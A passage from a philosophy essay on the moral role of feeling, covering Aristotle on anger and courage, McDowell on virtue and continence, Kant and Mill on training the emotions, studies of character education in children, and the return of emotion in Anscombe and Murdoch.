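The first friend shouts at the clerk and then at the pharmacist, who was in the back room and heard nothing. He rejects the clerk's apology and is still furious a month later. He is right to be angry about the remark, but he is wrong to be angry with the pharmacist, and his anger at the clerk is too violent and lasts too long. In Book 4 Aristotle says that nobody goes wrong in every way at once, because such a person would be unbearable.

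The second friend hears the remark, feels nothing and takes the medicine home. Aristotle would blame him too, because the insult didn't bother him. Aristotle thinks that people seem foolish and unlikely to defend themselves if they do not get angry when they should, and that it is "slavish" to put up with insults to one's friends. Keeping quiet need not be a fault, since the friend might have had a good reason for it, such as not wanting to embarrass the neighbour further.

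The third friend is angry with the clerk and nobody else. She tells him, in front of the same queue, that what he said was cruel and untrue. When he apologises she accepts it, and her anger is gone by the time she gets home. Aristotle calls this good temper. He thinks it lies closer to too little anger than to too much, because a good-tempered person makes allowances and is not vengeful.

That last remark fits awkwardly with his definition, because if anger is an impulse to take revenge, it is unclear how someone can be angry in the right way without being vengeful. Perhaps the third friend wants the clerk to take back the insult in front of the people he was trying to amuse, but not to suffer any further. Readers who think even this much revenge is wrong would have to put anger, as Aristotle defines it, on the same list as spite and envy.

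In *Virtuous Emotions* (2018), Kristján Kristjánsson applies the idea of a mean to emotions that Aristotle neglected or rejected. Gratitude, for example, lies between ingratitude and obsequious thankfulness. Kristjánsson thinks gratitude, jealousy and grief are virtuous because they uphold what people deserve. Sara Protasi, reviewing the book, doubts that desert should have such a large role. She imagines a man who grieves for his abusive father, partly for the good moments of his childhood and partly because his father can now never apologise. The father doesn't deserve it, but the son's grief seems fitting and even noble, because it expresses what the relationship meant to him. Protasi also criticises Kristjánsson using Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault we are most prone to, as people straighten a bent stick by bending it the other way. She argues that most of us are too ready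 to see others punished, so we should be wary of emotions that depend on what people deserve.

Her example suggests there is no single standard for right feeling. The third friend's anger is fitting because the clerk wronged someone, while the son's grief is fitting because he loved someone. Aristotle can allow for this, since he never says that one consideration determines the right amount of every feeling.

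### Virtue, continence and the three helpers

Aristotle's account of feeling lets him distinguish people who do the same thing. In Book 7 he sets continence and incontinence beside virtue and vice. A continent person knows that his desires are bad, and reason keeps him from following them. An incontinent person knows that an act is bad and does it anyway because of passion. A vicious person does it on principle, since he thinks he ought to pursue the pleasure in front of him. The virtuous person acts as the continent one does but has no bad desires to overcome.

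Aristotle discusses these states mainly in relation to bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex, but people in his time already spoke of incontinence with respect to anger, honour and money. In this wider sense, the reluctant helper is continent if he ought not to have wanted to stay at home. He did the right thing for a good reason, and Aristotle would praise him for it. A neighbour who knew he ought to visit but gave in to his wish to watch television would be incontinent. One who stayed at home because he thought sick people should look after themselves would be vicious.

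The glad helper may be virtuous, but her gladness doesn't prove it. Aristotle says that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a firm character. If the helper went because she likes being thanked, she fails the second condition. If she would lie to get her neighbour more painkillers, her affection is not yet a virtue. McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that a person who is merely gentle with other people's feelings will sometimes indulge one person at the expense of another's rights. Since a virtue should lead only to right conduct, a truly kind person must also notice when fairness matters more. McDowell infers that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. That makes full virtue very rare, but it also answers Kant's complaint that sympathy leads to right action only by luck, because kindness,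 as McDowell understands it, includes the judgement that Kant thought sympathy lacked.

The unmoved helper does not fit any of the four states. She isn't continent, because she had no contrary desire to master. Since Aristotle thinks that thought alone moves nobody to act, he would say that she did want to help. But she lacks pity, which he lists among the feelings that people can have too little of. She resembles the second friend at the pharmacy, though she acted and he did not.

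Feeling can do more in this ranking than agree with reason, since Aristotle also praises someone whose feelings were better than his decision. In Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to trick a wounded man with a lie. Neoptolemus agrees but cannot keep it up, because lying pains him. Aristotle denies that he is incontinent, since the pleasure that moved him was a noble pleasure in the truth. His case resembles Huckleberry Finn's and shows why right feeling is worth having even for people who reason carefully. Someone clever may talk us into a bad plan, and hating to carry it out can help us stop.

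### Does a virtuous person feel tempted?

Aristotle's ranking assumes that virtue differs in kind from very successful self-control. McDowell argues that this difference would disappear if virtuous people decided what to do by weighing reasons. Suppose a brave soldier gives the danger some weight as a reason to run away, but concludes that the reasons for staying are better. It would seem natural for him to feel an inclination to run in proportion to that weight. As long as his inclinations matched his reasons, he would always do the right thing, and nothing would distinguish him from someone who is merely continent.

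McDowell therefore proposes that virtue silences competing reasons instead of outweighing them. The brave soldier knows that he may die, but in this situation he doesn't see that as a reason to leave. Likewise, a virtuous helper might love quiet evenings and look forward to tomorrow's, but with a sick man next door tonight, she doesn't count a quiet evening as a reason to stay home. The reluctant helper does count it as a reason, decides that it is outweighed, and goes to help. McDowell thinks this helper's desire for a quiet evening has kept him from fully seeing what the situation requires.

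McDowell's view makes virtue a kind of perception, and many philosophers would object that perception moves people to act only if they also want something. Aristotle seems to agree, since he says in Book 6 that perception does not originate action. McDowell could reply that the virtuous person's perception is different from the bare kind that humans share with animals. Someone who sees that her neighbour needs her already sees the situation as a person who cares about him would. But then caring helps to explain what she sees, so it is misleading to say that virtue is only a way of seeing.

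Other critics think silencing makes virtue look inhuman. In *The price of virtue*, Anne Margaret Baxley argues that doing right can involve a loss, and that a wise person recognises it. If the helper misses her sister's only concert to sit with her neighbour, it would be strange if the concert no longer seemed to matter to her. Liberti (2022), in *Virtue and Continence*, identifies the same worry, that a virtuous person would feel no attachment to what she gives up and so suffer no real loss.

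But Aristotle's distinction is hard to keep without silencing. Some critics of McDowell say that virtuous people can regret what they give up as long as they have no desire to do otherwise. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that this position is unstable, because if the virtuous helper may justifiably feel sad about missing the concert, there is no principled reason she may not also feel drawn to go.

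McDowell's position is defensible if silencing applies only to reasons for action. He says himself that the courageous person still cares about staying alive. Similarly, the helper can think that the concert is wonderful and be sorry to miss it without treating it as a reason to leave a frightened man alone. People do seem to react this way. A parent whose child is in hospital may be sorry to lose a holiday but not be tempted to go. It is less clear that virtue always requires this reaction. If the neighbour had only a cold, a helper who didn't count her sister's concert as any reason to go would be missing something important.

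### Why brave people feel pain

Courage is the hardest case for the view that virtuous people do the right thing gladly. In Book 2 Aristotle says that a brave man enjoys standing his ground, or at least isn't pained by it. In Book 3 he says that death and wounds pain the brave man, and that the more virtuous and happy he is, the more the thought of death pains him, because he has more to lose. Aristotle compares him to a boxer, who wants the crown but still feels the blows. He concludes that exercising a virtue is not always pleasant, except insofar as it achieves its aim.

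The brave man also feels fear. Someone who feared nothing, not even earthquakes, would be mad or insensible. How, then, does a brave man who is afraid and in pain differ from a continent man?

The best Aristotelian answer is that virtue requires feelings that fit the situation, and pleasant feelings do not always fit. Death is a great loss for a man with a good life, so his pain fits. The reluctant helper's distaste does not fit if it comes from seeing a sick man's needs as an imposition. If the neighbour were dying, a helper who stayed cheerful would be less virtuous than one who grieved. This answer corrects the statement in Book 2, but it agrees with everything Aristotle says about the mean. It also means we can't tell a virtuous person from a continent one merely by asking who is suffering.

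Fear usually makes people want to get away. If the brave man has this desire and overcomes it, he seems to be continent rather than virtuous. Aristotle could reply that fear of the right degree does not include a desire to run when running would be shameful, though soldiers may doubt this. A more modest claim is that fear may make the brave man flinch, but he never thinks of escape as something he might choose.

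Aristotle also describes people who only look brave. Professional soldiers hold their ground while they think they are stronger, and run once they are outnumbered. Like Kant's merchant, they do the right thing only while it suits them. Angry men rush at danger because they are hurt, as wounded animals do. Brave men act because it is noble to do so, but Aristotle says that "passion aids them". He thinks the boldness that comes from passion would be courage if choice and the right motive were added to it. Kant worried about letting other motives cooperate with duty, whereas Aristotle thinks strong feeling can support a noble motive.

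### When does difficulty show more virtue?

Most people admire someone who does right with difficulty, and Aristotle supports this view when he says that virtue is concerned with what is harder. *Temptation and Easy Virtue* contrasts two ideals behind such reactions, the unified soul and the soul that overcomes temptation. One argument for unity is that if desires embody judgements, a tempted person is partly judging falsely, and it would be better not to. Another is that religious people praise God's goodness even though an omnipotent being would resist temptation easily.

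Both ideals seem right about some cases. Philippa Foot (1978) explains why in the title essay of *Virtues and Vices*. Acting well takes more virtue when circumstances make it hard, but if it is hard because of a fault in the person's character, some virtue is missing. A poor man who returns a lost purse shows more honesty than a rich man who does the same, because poverty makes it harder to be honest. But if a man finds it hard to return the purse because he is tempted to steal, the temptation shows that he isn't fully honest.

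Rosalind Hursthouse uses the same distinction in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) to reconsider Kant's examples. The man who keeps helping others while grieving may be fully virtuous, because his difficulty comes from his circumstances. The naturally cold man's difficulty is part of his character, so an Aristotelian need not admire him as much.

How we should judge the reluctant helper depends on why he is reluctant. If he is exhausted after a night shift, his visit shows more kindness than the glad helper's, but if he finds other people's troubles tedious, it shows less. Suppose instead that he dislikes sickrooms because he watched his father die in one. That dislike is now part of him, though it began as something that happened to him, and it doesn't reflect badly on what he cares about. This suggests that we should ask whether the obstacle shows that he cares too little about something that matters,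 rather than whether it is inside or outside him.

Aristotle judges bad conduct in a similar way. He thinks a man who overindulges with hardly any appetite is worse than one who does so from a strong appetite, since the first man would presumably behave even worse if he were strongly tempted.

Kant could again object that this is unfair to people who are cold by nature. Aristotle argues that we are partly responsible for our characters, because we control the acts that form them, even if we don't notice the gradual change. He compares this to falling ill through careless living. This answer is incomplete, since people don't choose their temperament or their parents. But Aristotle is describing what a good person is, and he doesn't claim that everyone has an equal chance of becoming one, which is one of his deepest differences from Kant.

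### Who decides where the mean is?

Kant rejects the doctrine of the mean in the *Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*. His example is good management of money, which is supposed to lie between prodigality and avarice. He argues that a spendthrift does not arrive at it by gradually spending less, nor a miser by gradually spending more. The two have different principles. The miser aims only to possess money, while the spendthrift aims to use it without any thought of keeping enough. Kant concludes that virtue differs from vice in the quality of a person's principle and not in degree. He also asks, "This mean between two extremes, who will assign it for me?", and objects that the doctrine is useless as a definition because it does not fix the degree.

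The argument about the miser is less damaging than Kant thinks. For Aristotle, virtue depends on the right motive as well as the right amount. He would agree that a miser who spent more but still loved money for its own sake would not have become generous. Similarly, the first friend at the pharmacy would not become good-tempered by lowering his voice if he were still determined to ruin the clerk.

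Kant's question about who will assign the mean is harder to answer. Aristotle answers that the person of practical wisdom will, but he admits that no formula can determine how long to be angry or with whom. The decision "rests with perception". He compares ethics to medicine and navigation, in which experts have to judge each case. McDowell defends him by arguing that no set of rules could capture what a good person knows, because however carefully we wrote them, a case would eventually arise in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong.

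McDowell supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man who has learned to add 2 writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he had written until then was compatible with continuing this way. If even "add 2" does not work like a machine that guarantees the next step, it is a prejudice to think that people act rationally only when a universal principle guides them.

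The example shows that following a rule always takes some judgement, but it does not show that rules are useless. Nearly everyone who learns to add 2 writes 1002 after 1000, whereas decent people often disagree about how angry to be. Still, Kant cannot consistently demand precision about everything, since he too leaves the helpers to judge how many evenings to give up.

Relying on perception raises a more serious problem. If the right amount of anger is what a wise person would feel, and we recognise wise people by their feeling the right amount, we need another way to tell whether the people we trust are wise. Aristotle observes in the *Rhetoric* that the rich expect respect from the poor, and rulers from their subjects, and that they are angry when they don't get it. A man who grew up among such people might find his anger at a disrespectful servant entirely fitting, and everyone whose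 judgement he admired would agree. With Kant's test, he can at least ask whether he could accept the same principle if he were the servant. An Aristotelian can ask this too, and can add that a person who had never felt the humiliation of being treated as unimportant might answer badly.

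## How does a person learn to feel and want the right things?

People who grow up expecting deference may be angry at the wrong things all their lives without realizing it. Aristotle, Kant and Mill all thought upbringing matters a great deal, but they disagreed about what it should change in a person.

Suppose four-year-old Maya has a box of crayons at nursery, and Leo, sitting next to her, has none. She wants to keep them all. Her father tells her to give Leo some, and she does so grudgingly. He hopes that in a few years she will share gladly, without being told to. What has to happen to her in between?

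### Learning by doing

Aristotle thinks that people are by nature neither good nor bad, but can become virtuous through habit. A stone falls by nature and can't be trained to rise, even if someone throws it upwards ten thousand times. We have eyesight before we use it, but we acquire virtue by practising it. We become just by doing just acts, as people become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. Practice can also make us worse. If Maya gives Leo only the broken crayons every time, she is practising meanness. Playing the lyre likewise produces bad players as well as good ones, so learners need a teacher as well as practice.

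Aristotle asks how people can become just by doing just acts, since it seems that they must already be just in order to do them. He replies that someone who doesn't know grammar can still write a grammatical sentence by luck or because another person tells him what to write. In the same way, Maya's father can get her to do a generous act before she is a generous person. To act generously, she must also choose to share for its own sake and from a settled character. Aristotle thinks nobody develops such a character without doing generous acts first. He compares people who hope to become good through philosophy alone to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but do nothing he says.

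This solves the logical puzzle but leaves a psychological one. Maya could hand over her crayons a hundred times because her father insists, and learn only that he wants her to. How could obeying him lead her to choose sharing for its own sake?

### Enjoying generosity before understanding it

Burnyeat (1980) gives the best-known answer in *Aristotle on learning to be good*. He starts from Aristotle's remark that only people with a good upbringing can benefit from lectures on ethics. They must already know that certain acts are noble or just ("the that") before lectures can help them understand why ("the because").

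Burnyeat argues that we come to know such things through habituation, much as we come to know through perception that fire is hot. His own example is sharing. A child may believe her parents when they tell her that it is just to share her belongings, but she has learned it for herself only when she values sharing for what it is, and therefore enjoys it. Similarly, people learn that skiing is enjoyable by learning to enjoy it. So Maya's father should get her to share often enough to discover that what he told her is true. She may still be unable to explain why sharing is good. She will need that understanding later, when she has to judge for herself what to do in a new situation.

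If a child likes sharing because her father praises her, or because another child lends her his scissors in return, she has learned to like what she gets for sharing. On Burnyeat's account, she has to enjoy sharing because it is generous or fair.

Critics find this hard to reconcile with what Aristotle says about learners. If Maya can enjoy the fairness of sharing, she seems to value fairness already, so her enjoyment can't explain how she came to value it. A child who is too fond of her crayons will find giving them away unpleasant. Aristotle says that a strict way of life stops being painful once people are used to it, but not that it becomes pleasant. Continent people repeatedly do the right thing and still have desires to do otherwise. Skiing may also be a poor comparison, since people start to enjoy it as they get better at it, and handing over a crayon takes no skill.

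On a rival reading, pain drives most moral progress. Aristotle says that most people respond to fear rather than shame, and avoid bad acts only because of the punishment. On this reading, learners start with that fear and come to feel ashamed of the act itself. Later they regret having acted badly, and they form better habits to avoid the regret. Eventually they regret even having wanted the wrong thing. They are ready to learn why good acts are good only after they reach this stage.

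Aristotle describes shame as a kind of fear of disgrace. He does not count it as a virtue because he thinks it is more like a feeling than a settled state, since people blush when they are ashamed just as they turn pale when they fear death. He praises shame only in the young, who live by their feelings and make many mistakes that shame can prevent. He thinks older people should not do anything they would need to be ashamed of.

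Maya might learn from shame that it was wrong to keep all the crayons, but she might also learn to hide the box. Unless something also makes giving attractive to her, she will become continent at best. Aristotle says that habits must prepare the soul for "noble joy and noble hatred" before arguments can do any good. Burnyeat's reading can also survive the objection that learners find sharing unpleasant, because a person can enjoy something about an act that isn't pleasant overall. Maya can miss her red crayon and still be pleased that Leo has something to draw with. Pain probably matters more early in this learning, and pleasure more later.

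Aristotle thinks that a city's laws should regulate how children are brought up, and that adults need laws too. But he thinks parents have an advantage. Their children already love them and are inclined to obey, and a parent can adapt the training to the child, just as a boxing coach does not teach every pupil the same style. A father who knows how much Maya loves the red crayon can start with the other crayons.

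### Why virtue is more than a habit for Kant

Kant objects to defining virtue as a habit of doing good acts, acquired through long practice. He says that unless the habit comes from firm principles, it is like a mechanism that isn't ready for every situation or safe from new temptations. If Maya shares only because she always has, she may stop when she gets a toy she likes better than crayons. She may also give away things that belong to her sister. Kant adds that people whose principles had become mere habit would no longer be choosing them freely. He concludes that virtue "always begins from the beginning" and that a person who isn't improving is getting worse.

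Aristotle could accept much of this, since he also thinks virtuous people choose their acts for their own sake and judge each situation as it comes. He and Kant disagree mainly about whether virtue can ever be secure. Aristotle thinks a virtuous character is firm and unchangeable, while Kant thinks that, because of our inclinations, we can never stop working at virtue.

### Disciplining wants and cultivating feelings

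In lectures of 1775–6, Kant told his students that inclinations need discipline and feelings need cultivation. Uri Eran argues that Kant largely kept to this view, and that it explains why he seems to recommend opposite treatments for what we call emotions. Discipline is constraint by rules to remove a tendency to break them. Cultivation means acquiring or improving an ability we can use for our ends.

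Kant describes in his lectures on ethics how discipline leads to cultivation. A person does her duty repeatedly, even when she wants to do something else, and often examines her conduct before her own conscience. This weakens the inclinations that oppose duty. After long practice she also begins to feel pleasure at good acts and displeasure at bad ones, which makes the remaining inclinations easier to control. She cannot produce this pleasure directly, but it comes if she keeps up the discipline.

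Eran thinks feelings and desires need different treatment because, for Kant, constraining someone involves giving them a reason. People cannot love someone merely because they ought to, but they can form a desire to do their duty by thinking about why it is their duty. So Maya cannot reason herself into being fond of Leo, but she can come to want to give him some by reflecting that it would be unfair to keep everything. Feelings need a less direct approach, such as looking for occasions to have them. Kant says, for example, that people can enjoy the arts and sciences in a way that increases their capacity to enjoy them. Eran makes an exception for affects, the sudden feelings that prevent reflection, because it would be unwise to bring them on deliberately. Kant also warns against disciplining our inclinations so harshly that we cannot enjoy life.

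This explanation doesn't quite work. Thinking about fairness may give Maya a new desire to share, but it does not remove her old desire to keep the crayons. She can't argue herself out of that desire, just as she can't argue herself into liking Leo. Reasons seem to govern what she does about her inclination, and only practice weakens the inclination itself. If so, feelings and inclinations are more alike than Eran suggests.

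### Does Kant want us to train our emotions?

Thomason (2017), in *A Good Enough Heart*, argues that Kant does not ask us to cultivate our feelings, leaving aside special moral feelings such as respect. The main obstacle to her reading is Kant's instruction to visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons, which many scholars take as advice to practise sympathy. Thomason thinks Kant is telling people who avoid these places to spare themselves pain that they should go because the people there need help.

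She also doubts that the practice would work. It is unclear how anyone could train the kind of sympathy we simply catch from other people. Visitors who often see suffering may get used to it and feel less. If they concentrate on their sympathy, they may strengthen it without making it wiser. They may also start to think they are too good-hearted to need duty, a danger Kant describes in the second *Critique*.

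On Thomason's account, Kant worries about emotions because they command our attention, and people need the strength of mind to direct it elsewhere. Kant's example of someone who lacks this strength is a suitor who could make a good marriage if he could overlook a wart on the woman's face. Someone who gets an infuriating letter shows strength of mind by waiting until the next day to answer it. Her anger may be justified, but it may still give her an incomplete view of the situation. Compassion and other strong feelings can take the place of reason until reason is strong enough, but Kant does not want us to rely on them afterwards.

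Thomason finds support in a sample lesson about sharing from the *Doctrine of Virtue*. A teacher tells his pupil to imagine having all possible happiness to keep or give away. The pupil answers that he would make other people happy too. The teacher takes this as proof of a good enough heart. To find out whether the pupil's head is good as well, he asks whether the pupil would give a lazy man soft cushions or a drunkard plenty of wine, and the pupil realises that he would not. Kant would presumably want Maya, too, to learn to ask whether people should have what she feels like giving them.

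Eran replies that Kant's "therefore" derives the duty to visit such places from the duty to cultivate sympathy, so the visits must be partly meant to cultivate it. He adds that the warning in the *Critique* is about teachers who urge people to imitate noble and heroic deeds. Eran's reading of Kant's text is more convincing, but Kant never explains how to keep frequent visits from dulling sympathy, so Thomason's practical doubts remain.

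### How doing good produces love

Kant is more definite about how action can change what we feel towards particular people. In his reading of the command to love your neighbour, doing good comes first and love follows from it. Kant calls this love a settled inclination to do good. If Maya shares with Leo because it is fair, and sees that he is pleased, she may grow fond of him.

Cohen, in *Kant on Moral Feelings, Moral Desires and the Cultivation of Virtue*, argues that this love is part of virtue and not just a welcome side effect, because it can only come from acting well for the right reason. She compares it to the contentment with oneself that Kant thinks people can feel only when they are already at least halfway to being moral. The desire to help becomes habitual, but virtue need not, because the person still has to choose whether to act on that desire.

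Love can surely grow in other ways. A nurse who took her job for the money may become fond of her patients simply by looking after them. Cohen could reply that the nurse's fondness is a different kind of feeling from the love that follows duty. But Kant asked how a man who rejoices at rescuing an unfortunate family could tell whether his joy came from sympathy or from having done his duty. If he cannot tell, his feelings are not much use to him as a sign of his virtue.

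### How Mill thought conscience develops

In the third chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill asks what could make people feel bound to promote the general happiness. Part of his answer is that they hope for the favour of God and other people and fear their displeasure. But he thinks the ultimate sanction, or source of moral motivation, is "a feeling in our own mind", a pain that people with a good moral education feel when they violate a duty. In practice it is mixed with sympathy, love, fear, religious feeling, childhood memories and the desire for other people's esteem. Mill believes that we acquire this feeling, but he still calls it natural, because speaking, reasoning and building cities are also natural to human beings, who have to learn to do them.

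Mill admits that early training could attach conscience to almost anything, however absurd or harmful. But he thinks that wholly artificial associations tend to dissolve when people analyse them. A utilitarian conscience is more durable because it is based on a powerful natural desire for unity with other people. People who live and work together get used to considering one another's interests, until they can hardly imagine doing otherwise.

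In the fourth chapter, Mill explains how people who desire only happiness can come to want virtue for its own sake. People first want money only for what it can buy, but many come to connect it so closely with pleasure that they want the money itself. He thinks much the same happens with virtue. Maya shares at first because it brings her praise and playmates, and because keeping everything gets her into trouble. In time she takes pleasure in sharing itself, and it becomes part of her happiness. Mill says that to make people want to be virtuous, we must get them to associate doing right with pleasure or doing wrong with pain. Habit can eventually keep them doing right even when they expect no pleasure from it. He values this habit because people need to be able to rely on one another's conduct.

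The comparison with money is awkward because a miser seems to have forgotten what money is for, and someone who loves virtue for itself might be making a similar mistake. Mill replies that the love of money often makes people harmful to others, whereas the love of virtue does more than anything else to make them a blessing to others. That is a good reason for Maya's father to want her to love sharing, but it doesn't show her what there is to love about it.

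### Mill's breakdown

Mill had been through an education of this kind. His father, the philosopher James Mill, taught him to take pleasure in whatever served the general good, and from the age of fifteen he wanted to reform the world. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and realised that he would not. *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* traces his question to a long-standing suspicion that he lacked the capacity for emotion. He carried on with his work "mechanically, by the mere force of habit".

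In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill faults his teachers for relying on praise and blame, reward and punishment, which have no natural connection with the things they are supposed to make us love or hate. They had also trained him to analyse everything. Analysis helps us see which things cause others, but it separates ideas that merely happen to have gone together in our experience. Mill concluded that it tends to wear away the feelings when people cultivate nothing else. He still believed that caring about the good of others was the surest source of happiness, but this belief did not make him care.

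Mill first felt some relief while reading the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel, who describes how, as a boy, he resolved to take his dead father's place in the family. Mill was moved to tears and was glad to find that he could still feel something. In 1828 he began to read William Wordsworth. The poems helped him because they described beautiful scenery and also expressed the feelings and thoughts it arouses. They gave him a pleasure that everyone could share and that would still exist when there was nothing left to reform.

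Mill concluded that people become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness, such as the good of others or an art pursued for its own sake. He also concluded that education must cultivate the feelings as well as the intellect, and that poetry, music and art are important means of doing so. He did not give up analysis, but he thought other kinds of cultivation were needed to correct it. Cultivating the feelings became one of the main points of his philosophy, and it helps to explain his later criticism of Bentham.

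Mill's friend John Roebuck objected that cultivating the feelings through the imagination was only cultivating illusions. Mill replied that a person can feel the beauty of a cloud at sunset intensely and still know that it is water vapour and obeys the laws of physics.

### Is trained feeling understanding or conditioning?

Conditioning can attach a feeling to something whether or not the feeling is appropriate. With enough sweets, someone could probably train Maya to enjoy either giving her crayons away or snatching Leo's. But if her feeling involves understanding, she is glad to share because she appreciates, for example, that Leo is no longer left out.

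Aristotle thinks training begins as something close to conditioning and should end in understanding. Maya's wants should change until she is glad to share, and she should eventually see why sharing is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* describes the process as clearing away obstacles. On this view, Maya's greed kept her from noticing Leo, and practice has removed it. But a child whose family taught him to enjoy humiliating servants might also feel that he had learned to see things as they are. Aristotle expects reasoning to complete what habit began, yet he says that people who live by passion will not listen to arguments. His account is therefore better at explaining how reasoning can improve a good upbringing than how it can correct a bad one.

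Kant denies that feelings are a kind of understanding. He thinks Maya should change the principle she acts on. She should come to see that she could not want everyone to keep everything for themselves, and she can see this while still wanting the crayons. People with a bad upbringing can therefore still improve, since they can examine their principles whatever they have learned to enjoy. But a four-year-old can hardly do that yet. Kant says in his lectures on education that discipline must first make children feel the constraint of laws, so he too begins with something other than understanding.

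Mill accepts that moral education works by association. It should change what gives Maya pleasure and pain. He can say that some associations are better than others because they have better effects, and also because they reflect real connections. Leo really is happier when he has something to draw with, and Maya can think about this without losing her pleasure in it. But Mill's own history shows that whether a feeling survives analysis is a poor test of whether it is justified. His desire for the general good had, by his own standard, the best possible object, yet analysis wore it away, while prejudices can last a lifetime in people who never examine them.

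How Maya acquired her feeling may matter less than what prompts it now. Suppose Leo has his own crayons and another child has none, or the crayons Maya has belong to her sister. If she still wants to give the crayons to Leo, she has probably just learned a routine. If she wants to give them to the other child, or to ask her sister first, she understands something about sharing, even if her father originally bribed her to do it.

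### Evidence from experiments and schools

In *Giving Preschoolers Choice Increases Sharing Behavior*, Nadia Chernyak and Tamar Kushnir (2013) studied three- and four-year-olds, about Maya's age, who could give something to an individual in need. Some chose between giving it and keeping it, some chose between giving it and letting it go to waste, and some were told to give it. Most of the children gave. When they later had new things to share with someone else, those who had given away something they could have kept shared more than the others. This fits Aristotle's view that people form their characters by choosing, and it suggests that Maya's father should sometimes ask her to share instead of ordering her to. But the experiment measured sharing only a short time later, so it does not show that the children had acquired a lasting disposition.

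School programmes that teach social and emotional skills have had modest effects on average. *The Impact of Enhancing Students' Social and Emotional Learning* (Durlak et al., 2011) combined studies of 213 programmes with 270,034 students, from kindergarten to high school. Roughly half of the studies assigned students or schools at random. Compared with control groups, students improved by 0.57 standard deviations on measures of skills such as recognising emotions and seeing another person's point of view. Their social behaviour improved by only 0.24, which would put the average participant ahead of about 59% of the control group. Learning to recognise what other people feel evidently doesn't guarantee that a child will treat them better. In the minority of studies that followed up at least six months later, the gains were 0.26 for skills and 0.17 for behaviour.

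Some large randomised trials have found no benefit. The Social and Character Development Research Consortium (2010) tested seven programmes in 84 American elementary schools and followed children from third to fifth grade. On average, the programmes did not improve the children's behaviour, social and emotional competence or schoolwork. However, many of the comparison schools already had character education, so the trial compared these programmes with ordinary practice rather than with no programme.

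Willem Kuyken and colleagues (2022) ran a trial of mindfulness lessons with 8,376 pupils at 84 British schools. The lessons taught pupils to notice and direct their attention, a skill that resembles the strength of mind Thomason finds in Kant. A year later, these pupils differed from the control group by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in risk of depression, social and emotional functioning, or well-being. The trial was mainly about mental health, so it provides little evidence on whether such training makes people behave better.

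Reasoning may also change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied the ethics of eating meat thought it was wrong to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the others. In campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The researchers could not tell whether the students were responding to the arguments, the video or what their classmates seemed to think.

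## Why did dismissing emotion come to count against a moral theory?

Aristotle, Kant and Mill all thought that moral philosophers should explain how people come to feel and want what they do. By the 1950s most moral philosophers in Britain had dropped the subject. By the 1990s many of their successors thought that a moral theory with no place for emotion must be false.

### How emotion dropped out of moral philosophy

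The neglect began with a theory that made emotion central to moral language. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that a statement tells us something about the world only if observation could help verify it. "Killing is wrong" fails this test, so he concluded that it merely expresses the speaker's disapproval. This view, known as emotivism, left philosophers little to say about the disapproval itself, which could be neither correct nor mistaken.

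R. M. Hare's view that moral statements are prescriptions was more influential at Oxford in the 1950s. On this view, someone who says that people ought to keep their promises is telling everyone, himself included, to keep them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Hare tried to derive the form of all moral judgements from the logic of "ought" and "good". He thought that reasoning could show people that their moral commitments were inconsistent, but could not otherwise challenge those commitments.

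According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, Hare and most moral philosophers of his time assumed that ethics was about which acts to perform, and much less about what kind of person to be. They also assumed that what goes on in someone's mind matters morally only when it leads to a choice or an act. There may also have been a cultural reason, as British academics had a marked distaste for public displays of strong passion, according to The New Republic's *Iris Murdoch*.

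### Anscombe, Murdoch and Williams

Elizabeth Anscombe and Iris Murdoch, who overlapped as students at Oxford, both came to reject this way of doing ethics. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) argued that philosophers should set moral philosophy aside until they had an adequate "philosophy of psychology". To explain why an unjust man is a bad man, for example, they would first need to know what sort of characteristic a virtue is. That would require knowing what a human action is, and how a person's motives and intentions affect what he can be said to be doing.

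She also thought Bentham and Mill had gone wrong from the start by assuming that pleasure was easy to understand. Since John Locke, philosophers had treated it as an inner impression, and she thought it superficial to make an inner impression the point of what people do. Someone who loves chess, for instance, would not be satisfied with a pill that produced the same pleasant feeling.

Anscombe most wanted to clarify the concepts of action, intention, pleasure and wanting, and was not asking for more attention to emotion in particular. Cremaschi argues in *Anscombe on the Philosophy of Psychology as Propaedeutic to Moral Philosophy* that we cannot simply equate her project with what philosophers now call moral psychology. Anscombe wanted to finish this project before returning to ethics, whereas Murdoch thought nobody could describe the mind properly without making moral judgements.

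Murdoch's best-known example, from *The Idea of Perfection* (1962), is of a woman, M, who thinks her son's wife, D, is beneath him. M finds D vulgar, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, but behaves well towards her and hides what she thinks. Murdoch then supposes that D has moved away or died, so that nothing M does can affect her. M begins to suspect that she has been snobbish and jealous, and makes herself think about D again. She gradually comes to see D as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch concludes that M has been doing something morally important, although her outward behaviour has not changed.

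Katsafanas (2024), in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, objects that Murdoch gives no reason to think M's later view, though more loving, is more accurate. Impartial observers might have agreed with M's first impression, and Murdoch herself calls love "the source of our greatest errors". This is a fair objection to the claim that love shows people as they are. But M was right to suspect her own jealousy whatever D was really like, and this is enough to show that what people do in their own minds can matter morally.

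The example shows less about feeling, because M chooses to reconsider D and her feelings change as a result. Kant could give her credit for the effort, since he thought a good will keeps its worth even if it achieves nothing. But Murdoch went further and held that morality concerns a person's whole "fabric of being", including what she finds funny or attractive. It reflects badly on a man if he is amused when someone mocks a disabled person, even though he did not choose to be amused.

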